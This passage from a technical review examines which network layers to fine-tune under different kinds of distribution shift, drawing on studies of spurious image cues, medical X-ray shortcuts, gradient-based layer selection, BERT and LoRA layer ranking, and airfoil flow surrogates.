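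In an earlier workshop paper, *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) compared types of skew by adding a patch-like cue to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. The cue affected the deeper layers more when it appeared on every image of a class than when it appeared on only some, and more when it marked one class than when it marked several. Which layers are affected therefore depends on how the cue relates to the labels, even with the same kind of patch.

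### How much a clean head recovers

Forgetting follows a very different pattern from encoding. When B grows from the input, the head accounts for 67% to 88% of forgetting under common skew, depending on the data set and the network.

The word "forgetting" makes this figure easy to misread. The head's share is the fraction of the lost accuracy that training only the head on clean data recovers. It compares the network where B contains every block except the head, so that only the head learns from clean data, with the fully skewed network, where B contains all six blocks. On Waterbirds, ResNet-18 loses 16.1 points to the skew and the head's share is 67%, so a clean head recovers about 10.8 points and leaves an error rate of about 7.4%. The other 33% of the damage comes from the lower blocks losing the core feature, in the sense that no clean head made up for it.

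Block 5 has a forgetting share of 28.6% on Waterbirds. Training it together with the head on clean data recovers about 96% of the loss and lowers the error rate to about 2.8%. The table repeats this calculation for other cases. Its last two columns are percentages calculated from the paper's averages.

| Data set | Network | All blocks clean | All blocks skewed | Only the head clean | Block 5 and the head clean |
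|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 4.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| Watermarked CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 7.2 | 52.4 | 18.2 | 8.4 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-18 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Waterbirds | VGG-11 | 2.5 | 25.3 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 5.9 | 19.4 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| CelebA | VGG-11 | 6.0 | 21.3 | 11.1 | 7.0 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 7.1 | 36.7 | 17.3 | 13.9 |

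In the six ImageNet cases, a clean head recovers most of the loss and a clean block 5 recovers most of the rest. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found on Waterbirds and CelebA that tuning the head did at least as well as tuning any other block or the whole network. The clean blocks here learned from as many images as the skewed ones throughout training, whereas Lee and colleagues had 400 images to tune a finished network. With so few images, tuning a whole extra block may lose as much accuracy to overfitting as it gains. An engineer with thousands of clean images would have a reason to tune the last block too.

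The last row shows how much the results depend on pretraining. Without ImageNet parameters, a clean head leaves an error rate of about 17.3%, and adding block 5 reduces it only to 13.9%, nearly twice that of a clean network. The rest of the loss comes from blocks 1 to 4, which together account for 23% of forgetting, compared with less than 5% in the pretrained network. Chew and Wang's Waterbirds networks, which also started from random parameters, had the same weakness when only their upper parts changed.

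The head's share of the forgetting also depends on the skew. For DeiT-Ti on watermarked CIFAR-10, it is 80.6% under common skew but 63.7% under rare skew, and much of the difference moves to block 5. The head's share is higher with SGD than with AdamW, at 84.5% under common skew and 71.6% under rare skew. The range of 67% to 88% is therefore probably too high for a data set like the original Waterbirds, whose skew is closer to the rare skew.

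### Predicting which changes help

Tsoy and Konstantinov also calculated that the data set and the network together explain 83.8% of the variation in the encoding shares, while the frequency of the skew and the optimiser explain 57.0% of the variation in the forgetting shares. The paper's introduction gives 87.0% and 62.3% instead. In networks trained from scratch, the data set and the network are also the main factors for forgetting.

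They then tested whether the measurements could guide training. They retrained DeiT-Ti, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on the skewed versions of all three data sets, changing the settings of one block or two neighbouring blocks at a time. They raised or lowered the learning rate by a factor of 3 and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, by a factor of 10. In another experiment, they trained the head, then briefly the whole network, and then froze all but one block. They recorded the share of the skew's damage that each change removed, then fitted an equation to predict this share from the affected blocks' encoding and forgetting.

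| Change to the block | R² of the fitted equation | Encoding and forgetting help to predict the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | 0.36 | Yes |
| Lower learning rate | 0.54 | Yes |
| All other blocks frozen | 0.32 | Yes |
| Higher weight decay | 0.07 | No |
| Lower weight decay | 0.05 | No |

An R² of 0.54 means that the equation leaves almost half of the variation in outcomes unexplained. Part of the fit also comes from separate terms for the first and last blocks, which don't use the measurements. Tsoy and Konstantinov fitted and assessed the equation on the same 99 cases (54 for freezing), so it would probably be less accurate on a new data set.

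Lowering the learning rate of a block with a high encoding share tended to reduce the damage, because it slows the learning of the cue. Lowering it in a block with a high forgetting share tended to increase the damage, because it slows layers that still have to learn the core feature.

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that layer-wise remedies for spurious cues, including surgical fine-tuning, should be specific to the data set and the architecture. The variation between data sets supports this. But all their interventions changed how a network learns from skewed data, so they tested how to prevent the damage, not whether encoding or forgetting shares predict the best block to tune afterwards on clean target data. An engineer with a finished network has to make that choice. Computing the shares also requires a clean version of the whole training set, and an engineer who had one would train on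 it.

### Noise and squares in medical images

Medical imaging researchers have looked for cues with cheaper methods, which need only one trained network and a probe at each layer. Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, applied this approach to cues such as text labels on scans. In a later paper, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, compared cues of different kinds. They trained ResNet-18 networks to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in 2,914 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. One network learned from the original images. The others learned from images with an artificial cue that always matched the diagnosis:

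- faint random noise over the whole image, as a scanner might produce
- a small square in a fixed position, standing in for a hospital tag
- a small square in a varying position, closer to a medical device

They then fitted a probe at each layer to predict the diagnosis. If f(x) is a probe's estimated probability of disease for image x, its confidence over a set of images is

C = Σ |f(x) − 0.5|.

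A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a confidence, C, of 0. For two images with estimates of 0.9 and 0.2, C is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Detecting a collapsed lung is hard, so if a network uses the right features, confidence should rise only gradually through its layers. High confidence in the early layers suggests that the network is using an easier cue.

With the noise cue, the network was far more confident than the clean network in the earliest layers. With either square, it became much more confident only in the later layers. Boland and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each cue is to detect. A single convolutional layer can respond to noise, because noise changes the relation between neighbouring pixels everywhere. To recognise a square, the network has to combine edges from a wider area.

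The noise cue therefore enters the network at the same depth where Lee and colleagues repaired noisy photographs. In both cases the early filters process the noise, although noise in a corrupted photograph hides the core feature, while noise used as a cue replaces it.

Like other probe results, these curves don't show how much the cue reduces accuracy, which Tsoy and Konstantinov measured. In *ICON Decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) object that methods for testing whether a concept is readable from a layer also pick out concepts merely correlated with the outcome, and that these methods' scores are not comparable across layers. The second objection matters less for Boland and colleagues, who compare two networks at the same layer.

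### Cues in real X-rays

There is less evidence on cues that nobody planted, but it mostly agrees with the results for planted ones. Hospitals often X-ray patients again after treating a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so the drain becomes a cue for the diagnosis. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 probes to the frozen ResNet-50 in MedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. Using two public collections of X-rays, they found patterns consistent with localised cues such as drains in the later layers and with scanner noise in the earlier ones. They also checked images by hand and found data quality problems in both collections. With real images, nobody knows which cues the network learned, so these patterns can't confirm either explanation.

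Transformers may concentrate attention to spurious cues in a few attention heads. Each transformer layer contains several of these heads (not to be confused with the classification head), and each one sets how much weight different patches of the image receive. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined 200 X-rays and found one head, in layer 8, that focused on the image's annotations in 79% of them. In those images, it gave the corners about 35 times as much attention as the lungs. In the rest, the ratio was 0.9. Two other transformers had a similar head, DeiT-Base in layer 9 and ViT-Large in layer 8.

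The layer numbers are similar, but DeiT-Base has 12 layers and ViT-Large has 24, so the attention heads are about three quarters and one third of the way up, respectively. The finding doesn't conflict with Tsoy and Konstantinov's result that no single block explains the damage, because an attention head can attend to an annotation without the prediction depending on it, and other units may carry the same information.

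### Guiding the intermediate layers

If a cue enters below the head, a remedy that acts on several layers should work better than one that acts only on the output. Boland and colleagues tested this with knowledge distillation, a method in which one network (the student) learns to match the predictions of another (the teacher). Their procedure is:

1. Set aside a fifth of the training images, balance the classes and make sure the cue is absent. Train the teacher on these images and then freeze it.
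2. Fit a probe at each of the teacher's layers.
3. Train the student on the remaining images, in which the cue predicts the diagnosis.
4. After each pass through the data, freeze the student briefly and refit its own probes.

The student minimises

L = L_CE + Σ_i D(p_i ‖ q_i),

where L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, and p_i and q_i are the probabilities that the student's and the teacher's probes give at layer i. The sum also includes the final outputs. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose that, at an early layer, the teacher's probe gives a probability of disease of 0.6. If the student's probe gives 0.95 because of the noise, the penalty is 0.33, and if it gives 0.65, the penalty is 0.005. The student therefore pays for confidence that the teacher could not reach at that depth without the cue.

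Boland and colleagues measured reliance on the cue by comparing the share of diseased patients the network detects when the cue matches the diagnosis with the share it detects when the cue contradicts the diagnosis. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, for chest X-rays with a cue that always matched the diagnosis in training.

| Cue | Ordinary training | Teacher guides only the final output | Teacher also guides five intermediate layers | Training on images without the cue |
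|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100.0 | 83.1 | 37.7 | 13.1 |
| Square, fixed position | 100.0 | 66.2 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Square, varying position | 99.1 | 42.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

A gap of 100 points means that the network relied entirely on the cue. Guiding the final output alone removed less than a fifth of the gap for noise and about a third for the fixed square. Guiding the intermediate layers as well removed most of the gap in every case. The noise cue was the hardest to remove, although it entered the network earliest.

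Overall accuracy also recovered. Boland and colleagues measure it by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen diseased patient above a healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With the fixed square, AUC on test images was 0.533 after ordinary training, 0.640 with guidance of the final output only, 0.747 with the intermediate layers and 0.755 for a network trained without the cue. On photographs of skin lesions the pattern was similar. (In the comparison of layer counts, the gaps for the varying square are identical on the X-rays and the skin images, so one of the two columns is probably a copying mistake.)

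These results support changing layers below the head but give little evidence about which ones. Guiding 5, 9, 13 or all 17 intermediate layers gave similar results. When Boland and colleagues guided fewer than 17, they picked the layers at random before each pass through the data, so the guidance reached the network's whole depth during training. They never compared guiding only the early layers with guiding only the late ones. If depth matters as their confidence curves suggest, guiding early layers should work best for noise and guiding late layers should work best for squares.

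The teacher's knowledge of the task mattered more for some cues than for others. With the fixed square, the teacher that had learned the task gave an AUC of 0.747, compared with 0.660 for a teacher trained only on ImageNet and 0.677 for a simple penalty on confident predictions at every layer. With noise in the X-rays, the task-trained teacher left a gap of 37.7 points, the ImageNet teacher 28.5 and the penalty 35.1, but the runs varied so widely that the three are hard to tell apart.

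Teachers helped even when they were small networks or were trained on few images. AlexNet, a small network from 2012, guided a ResNet-18 to an AUC of 0.74 with the fixed square. On the skin images, a teacher trained on only 56 photographs substantially reduced the student's reliance on the cue, though larger teaching sets worked better. Cues left in the teaching set did more harm when they were easy to detect. With the varying square, the student did about as well as a clean network even when 15% of the teacher's diseased images contained the square. With noise or a fixed square, 5% was enough to make the student perform worse.

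The method acts during training, like Freeze then Train, so a hospital would have to retrain a finished network to use it. Its strongest results come from artificial cues in convolutional networks. In a test on synthetic brain scans with a subtler cue, where the shape of the brain agreed with the diagnosis in 65% of cases, the student relied on the cue less than an ordinarily trained network did but more than a clean one. Boland and colleagues compared their method with several ways of altering or reweighting the training images, which they ran with the recommended settings and no tuning. They did not compare it with refitting a head on the teacher's clean images. Kirichenko and colleagues' results suggest that this might also close much of the gap, provided the student's layers had learned to recognise a collapsed lung.

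## Choosing the layers automatically, in image, language and physics models

Engineers often don't know what kind of shift they face, and Tsoy and Konstantinov's block-by-block measurements require a clean copy of the whole training set. An engineer who has only a trained network and a small labelled target set must use the target data to choose which layers to change.

### Tuning every block in turn

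The most reliable procedure is the one Lee and colleagues call Cross-Val, which produced the "best single block" figures in the earlier sections. It tunes each block separately and keeps the one that does best on held-out target images. For a ResNet-50, with the three learning rates they tried, this takes fifteen runs, compared with three for full fine-tuning.

The sweep also needs enough held-out images to rank the blocks reliably. With 100 held-out images and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so a block that is truly 2 points better than another can easily score lower. The candidates should also include full fine-tuning, because a sweep over single blocks returns one of them even when tuning any single block is not enough.

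### Auto-RGN: the size of the gradient

Lee and colleagues also tested two ways of choosing layers from the gradients during a single tuning run. Both treat each tensor separately. A tensor is one table of parameters, and a layer's weights and offsets count as two tensors. The norm of a tensor, written ‖θ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Auto-RGN (for "relative gradient norm") works as follows:

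1. For each tensor θ, compute the gradient g of the loss on the target data.
2. Compute the ratio RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖.
3. Rescale the ratios so that they lie between 0 and 1.
4. Multiply the base learning rate by each tensor's rescaled ratio, and train for one pass through the data at those rates.
5. Repeat from step 1 until training ends.

The idea is that layers with large gradients may carry more information about the target task. The table shows the method applied to three invented tensors, with a base learning rate of 0.001 and every ratio divided by the largest.

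| Tensor | ‖g‖ | ‖θ‖ | RGN | Multiplier | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer filters | 0.6 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Middle-layer weights | 0.9 | 15 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| Head weights | 0.3 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The middle layer has the largest gradient, but the first layer gets the highest learning rate because its gradient is largest relative to its size. No tensor is frozen, but the head would be if step 3 subtracted the smallest ratio before dividing, because its multiplier would then be 0.

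Auto-RGN would start well in the linear example from the section on constructed cases, where the first layer needed repair, because the head's gradient is exactly zero at the start and only the first layer trains. This advantage shrinks as training proceeds. If b₃ had risen to 0.5 with everything else unchanged, the ratios would be 0.67 for the first layer and 0.5 for the head, and the head would train at three quarters of the full rate.

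The ratio can also change when the network's predictions don't. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every output the same, but it halves the gradient of the doubled layer and doubles the gradient of the halved one. The doubled layer's ratio is therefore divided by 4, and the halved layer's is multiplied by 4. If the first two tensors in the table belonged to adjacent layers, this rescaling would change their ratios to 0.075 and 0.24, and Auto-RGN would favour the middle layer instead. Kumar, Shen and colleagues found a version of this problem in practice, where pretraining with AdamW left some networks with unusually large gradients in the first layer.

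### Auto-SNR: the noise in the gradient

Auto-SNR (for "signal-to-noise ratio") freezes tensors whose gradients vary too much from one input to another. For a single parameter, the ratio is the squared mean of its gradient over a batch of inputs, divided by the variance. If four images give gradients of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, the mean is 1 and the variance 0.02, so the ratio is 50. If they give 2, −2, 1 and −1, the mean is 0 and so is the ratio. The method averages the ratios within each tensor, rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1, and freezes every tensor below a threshold. (The formula printed in the paper takes the mean and variance over a tensor's parameters for each input, which doesn't match its description in words.)

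Lee and colleagues reason that a noisy gradient is more likely to distort what the network learned in pretraining. They list Auto-SNR as a method that needs one run, but they also tuned its threshold, which takes another run for each value tried.

### Results on the seven image data sets

The table shows accuracy on target data in per cent. The average ranks cover only the six methods that Lee and colleagues classify as needing one run, so the sweep is not ranked.

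| Data set | Level of shift | All layers | Auto-SNR | Auto-RGN | Sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Input | 79.9 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet-C | Input | 50.7 | 49.9 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
| Living-17 | Feature | 92.8 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| Entity-30 | Feature | 79.3 | 77.3 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-Flip | Output | 85.9 | 17.3 | 87.7 | 93.8 |
| Waterbirds | Output | 88.0 | 86.3 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
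| CelebA | Output | 82.2 | 78.5 | 82.2 | 86.2 |
| Average rank | | 2.71 | 4.14 | 1.29 | not ranked |

Auto-RGN has the best average rank by a wide margin and never does worse than full fine-tuning. But its average gain over full fine-tuning across the seven data sets is only 0.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the sweep. Auto-RGN achieves about half of the sweep's gain on corrupted images and most of it on new subtypes, but only an eighth on the output-level shifts. It gains nothing on Waterbirds and CelebA.

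Auto-RGN trails the sweep by 6.1 points on CIFAR-Flip, and part of the reason may again be the higher learning rates tried for last-layer tuning. Auto-RGN's multipliers never exceed 1, so its head never trained at more than a hundredth of the highest rate in the sweep. Every method had the same choice of rates on Waterbirds and CelebA, so something else must explain the gaps there. A likely explanation is that a large gradient shows only that a small change to a tensor would lower the loss quickly, not that the tensor needs to change. In CIFAR-Flip, for example, the relabelled cats produce large gradients in lower layers that need no repair.

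Auto-SNR's 17.3% accuracy on CIFAR-Flip is not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Lee and colleagues say only that the method struggles to find the right layers. A possible reason is that a weight that has to change can look noisy, because its gradient differs between classes. For example, if an entry of z is 1 for cats and 0 for all other images, the head weight connecting it to the old cat class has a gradient of about 1 for the tenth of the images that show cats and 0 for the rest. The mean is 0.1 and the variance 0.09, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.11. If the entry were also 1 for frogs, whose new label is the old cat class, the gradients from cats and frogs would cancel and the ratio would be 0.

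### The order of unfreezing as a clue

Gradual unfreezing starts by training one block and adds the others one by one, so it avoids choosing a fixed set of layers. Its average rank was 4.0 when it started with the last layers and 4.71 when it started with the first, both worse than full fine-tuning. Penalizing parameter changes gave an average rank of 3.28.

Comparing the two orders still gives a clue about where a shift lies, and it takes only two runs. Starting with the first layers was better on both corruption data sets and worse on the other five. The smallest differences are within the noise, but the better order matches the assigned level of shift every time. The comparison cannot distinguish a feature-level shift, in the middle of the network, from an output-level shift, at the end, because both favour starting with the last layers.

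### Auto-RGN on a network with one noisy block

Lee and colleagues also ran Auto-RGN on the networks they had damaged by adding noise to one block or to the head. It reached 92.0% to 92.8% in the four cases, compared with 87.8% to 92.0% for full fine-tuning. Auto-RGN did about as well as tuning only the damaged part, although it was not given the location of the damage. During training, the layers in the damaged part accumulated higher multipliers than the others.

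The largest gain, 4.2 points, came with noise in the first block, the only case where full fine-tuning had done clearly worse than tuning only the right block. The test is easier than a real shift because random noise in a block's weights creates an obvious error to correct.

### Ranking the layers of BERT

Sweeps become expensive in language models, which can have dozens of layers. Lodha, Belapurkar and colleagues (2023), in *On Surgical Fine-tuning for Language Encoders*, ranked the layers of BERT before tuning, using Fisher information. For a parameter θ_j, this is

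F_j = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_j)²,

where x is an input and y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions. It measures how strongly a small change in the parameter would alter those predictions. Lodha and colleagues combined the values within each layer by taking their norm, using about 100 examples from each task. They then tuned only the layers with the highest scores.

Fisher information measures sensitivity rather than error. If a network's predicted probabilities were exactly right on the target data, the average gradient of its loss would be zero and Auto-RGN would not favor any layer, but the Fisher scores would still be positive and rank the layers.

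The tasks come from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests. The table shows a selection, with scores multiplied by 100.

| Task | All layers | Highest-ranked layer | Top five layers | Lowest-ranked layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 58.2 | 42.2 | 57.1 | 20.8 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 84.6 | 80.6 | 84.8 | 68.4 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 82.9 | 77.8 | 81.7 | 73.0 |
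| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 90.5 | 85.1 | 89.3 | 89.9 |
| RTE (entailment, small data set) | 62.0 | 55.2 | 56.6 | 58.1 |
| STSB (how similar are two sentences?) | 57.4 | 46.4 | 53.9 | 52.5 |
| CB (is the writer committed to a claim?) | 80.4 | 62.5 | 66.1 | 39.3 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 70.7 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Lodha and colleagues conclude that tuning a few layers is close to full fine-tuning and often better. Their scores were close on most of the 15 tasks, but tuning the top five layers beat full fine-tuning on only one (MRPC), tied on three and did worse on eleven. The ties are weak evidence, because on those tasks the score was identical whichever layers they tuned. The model had probably learned to give the same answer to every question.

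The ranking is only moderately useful. Excluding three ties, the lowest-ranked layer beat the highest-ranked one on 5 of 12 tasks, including QNLI, where it was better by 4.8 points. But on CoLA, MRPC and CB, the highest-ranked layer was better by 12 to 23 points. The rankings hardly changed over ten passes through the training data, so an engineer could compute them once before tuning.

Lodha and colleagues also sorted some tasks by their sensitivity to changes of domain, context or time, and concluded that Fisher scores work for domain and environmental shifts but not for temporal drift. But they did not measure how far the language in any task had changed over time, and the tasks they assigned to temporal drift, RTE and STSB, were among those where the method had done poorly. As with the natural image shifts, the labels describe the results without testing whether the kind of shift predicts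 them.

### Choosing layers for LoRA

Language models are now often tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a layer's pretrained weights W and adds a trainable correction BA to them. Because the matrices B and A are narrow, the correction has few parameters. If W has 1,536 rows and columns, it has about 2.4 million parameters, while a rank-16 correction has only 49,152. The standard practice is to add a correction to every layer, but two papers from October 2026 examine which layers need one.

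Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, tuned a 24-layer Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on four sets of instructions covering Chinese, English, code and dialogue. They then intervened on one component at a time and measured how much the probability of the tuned model's first-choice word changed. They used these changes to score each layer's contribution to the tuned model's behaviour, and compared the seven highest-scoring layers for each data set.

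The overlap between the two sets, measured as the number of layers in both divided by the number in at least one, averaged 39.5%. For sets of seven layers, this corresponds to about four shared layers.

| Pair of data sets | Overlap | Shared layers out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and English instructions | 75% | 6 |
| English instructions and code | 27.3% | 3 |
| Chinese instructions and code | 27.3% | 3 |
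| Chinese instructions and dialogue | 27.3% | 3 |

Two random sets of seven layers out of 24 would share two on average, so an overlap of three is not much more than chance. All four data sets shared only the first three layers. Changing the language of the instructions changed almost all of the surface text but barely changed the list of layers, while switching from instructions to code changed most of the list. This suggests that the important layers depend more on the task than on the appearance of the input. Some of the variation is noise, though. In a related measurement that scored the same model before tuning, repeated samples from one distribution agreed on only about 5.5 of the seven layers.

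Zuo and colleagues built on this with Adaptive-LoRA, which scores the layers before any tuning. For each of a few dozen inputs, it replaces one layer's attention output with zeros and records the change in the probability of the model's first-choice word. It then does the same for the layer's other main component, the feed-forward block, and adds the two changes. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5 without the attention output and to 0.7 without the feed-forward output, the score is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The layers with the highest average scores receive corrections.

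On eight commonsense tests, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 59.1% with corrections in 8 of its 28 layers and 56.9% with corrections in all of them. The gain was 1.2 to 2.2 points on the four models of up to 3 billion parameters, but zero at 8 billion and −0.2 at 32 billion. Those figures come from single runs. Averaged over three runs, the two larger models gained 0.2 points each with the same amount of training data.

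A separate test with a 36-layer model supports the calculated choice of layers but not the claim that tuning fewer layers is better. It measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Tuning 12 layers gave a perplexity of 12.3 with the calculated choice, 14.1 with the first 12 layers, 15.0 with the last 12 and 16.4 with random layers. Tuning all 36 gave 5.75. With four layers, the first four did about as well as the calculated choice (21.06 against 21.05). With 28 or more, the first layers worked better than the calculated choice.

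Zuo and colleagues also chose layers using one kind of data and trained on another. On English instructions, layers chosen from English instructions gave 75.2% accuracy and layers chosen from code gave 73.5%. Random layers gave 70.2%, although the paper doesn't state which training data was used for that figure. If the comparison is fair, about two thirds of the gain over random layers came from layers that are useful for both tasks.

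Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, used a simpler score. For each layer, they computed the cosine similarity between its input and output vectors for the last word of a prompt. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A layer that turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) has a similarity of 0.71, and one that turns it into (1, 0.2) has 0.98. They averaged each layer's similarity over 100 prompts and tuned only the layers whose average was below 0.85.

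Layers with low similarity tended to have high Fisher scores. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.76 to −0.91 across four models and two tasks. A theorem in the paper gives a lower bound on a layer's Fisher score that rises as similarity falls, but the bound includes a constant that varies by layer, so it doesn't guarantee that a layer with lower similarity has a higher score.

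Because LoRA can damage abilities unrelated to the new task, Pang and colleagues tuned four models on mathematics problems and tested them on both mathematics and commonsense questions. As a control, they applied corrections to the same number of randomly chosen layers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with mathematics first and commonsense second.

| Model | Before tuning | All layers | Random layers | Chosen layers |
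|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6 / 33.4 | 51.8 / 25.8 | 51.4 / 27.1 | 52.2 / 31.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.0 / 59.1 | 65.8 / 43.8 | 65.3 / 56.7 | 66.9 / 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.3 / 32.0 | 64.0 / 25.4 | 64.3 / 29.1 | 64.8 / 34.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.1 / 64.4 | 55.4 / 37.0 | 55.7 / 38.5 | 56.2 / 46.2 |

On mathematics, the chosen layers beat random ones by only 0.5 to 1.6 points, so almost any subset would work about as well. The choice matters more for commonsense questions, where the lead was 1.4 to 7.7 points. This resembles the theory of feature distortion, in which freezing layers helps by protecting what the network already does well.

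The commonsense scores may also reflect whether the model answers in the expected format, not just the knowledge it retained. Llama-3-8B scored 32% before tuning, close to guessing on multiple-choice questions, and 61.7% after ordinary LoRA training on computer code, which probably did not teach it that much common sense.

These language studies cannot settle whether the best layers depend on the kind of shift, because in every case the new data came with a new task. Zuo and colleagues and Lodha and colleagues found that the important layers vary between tasks. Pang and colleagues, however, found similar profiles for mathematics and code, with Fisher scores high in the early layers, lower in the middle and higher again at the end. Testing whether the kind of shift matters would require keeping the task fixed and changing the data in known ways.

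### Airfoils: changing the data but not the task

A study of fluid dynamics comes closer to such a test. Engineers calculate the flow of air around a wing by solving equations numerically, which is slow, so researchers train networks called surrogates to predict the solutions. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (September 2026), Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues trained a surrogate on 254,909 solutions for one family of airfoils (wing cross-sections). The surrogate is a U-Net, in which an encoder compresses the input and a decoder expands it into the predicted flow.

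They then applied the surrogate to a different family of airfoils in two versions. One changed only the shapes, and the other also added a model of the point where smooth flow over the wing turns turbulent. The ranges of air speed, wing angle and Reynolds number (which compares the effects of inertia and viscosity) stayed the same. Before tuning, the surrogate's average error in lift, the upward force on the wing, was 0.88 of the average lift for the new shapes and 0.94 for the version with the added model, which is hardly better than predicting zero lift.

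To learn about the shift, Pochinapeddi and colleagues varied how much of the network they tuned. They tuned on 1,000 solutions from the new family and tested on more than 10,000 solutions for airfoils the network had not seen. One option froze every pretrained weight and trained an adapter, a set of small convolutional modules added alongside the existing layers. The table gives the average error in lift.

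| What training may change | Share of the network's parameters | New shapes | New shapes and added physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.4951 | 0.3300 |
| Normalisation layers and head | 0.05% | 0.0566 | 0.0602 |
| Adapter modules | 5% added | 0.0412 | 0.0487 |
| Decoder | 35% | 0.0399 | 0.0493 |
| All layers | 100% | 0.0387 | 0.0478 |
| All layers of a new network with random parameters | 100% | 0.0537 | 0.0605 |

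Tuning only the normalisation layers and the head removed most of the original error, but a network trained from scratch on the same 1,000 solutions did as well or better. Pretraining therefore gave no advantage when tuning could only rescale the pretrained features and change how the head combined them. Pochinapeddi and colleagues conclude that the two airfoil families differ in more than the scale of the features the network already computes.

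Their comparison with a network trained from scratch is a useful check that Lee and colleagues did not report. Without it, tuning the normalisation layers and the head would look like a success, because it achieved 96% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on the new shapes. The comparison shows that pretraining contributed nothing to this result.

The adapter did much better. It recovered 83% of the advantage of full fine-tuning over training from scratch, which suggests that the frozen features contained most of what the new task needed but had to be combined differently. In a control experiment, the same adapter on a frozen network with random parameters had an error of 0.1117, about twice that of a network trained from scratch, so the adapter's success depended on the pretrained features.

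Full fine-tuning had an error 0.0025 lower than the adapter's on the new shapes. These figures come from one sample of training data, and the error of full fine-tuning varied by more than that gap, from 0.0360 to 0.0394, across three different starting settings. The advantage is small but probably real, because full fine-tuning also had the lowest error with the added physics, and again in both cases when the 1,000 solutions were spread over more airfoils.

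A shift like this can require changes throughout the network, because the flow at each point depends on the whole shape of the airfoil and a new family of shapes can alter what the network must compute at every scale. Auto-RGN would then have little basis for favouring one block, and a sweep over single blocks would return only the best of several inadequate choices. Changes at many depths do not necessarily require many trainable parameters. The adapter had a seventh as many as the decoder and performed about as well, because it could change the representations along the whole network. Normalisation layers also reach every depth, but they can only rescale and shift channels.

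A small set of layers might still have worked. The decoder was the only large contiguous part that Pochinapeddi and colleagues tuned by itself, and they did not try the encoder or any single block. Freezing layers is useful when data is scarce, and data was less scarce here than one might expect from 1,000 solutions, because the network has to predict about 100,000 values for each solution (four quantities at 25,536 points).

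The kind of shift had little effect on the ranking of the options. For both the new shapes and the added physics, full fine-tuning was best, the decoder and the adapter came close behind, and tuning the normalisation layers and head was no better than training from scratch. The kind of shift had more effect on the value of pretraining. With 1,000 solutions, the pretrained network matched one trained from scratch on about 3.3 times as many for the new shapes and 2.6 times as many for the added physics. With 10,000 solutions, the factors fell to 1.4 and 1.7. With all 36,412 solutions for the new shapes, the error was 0.0262 with pretraining and 0.0266 without it, so an engineer with that much data would gain little from repairing the old network.
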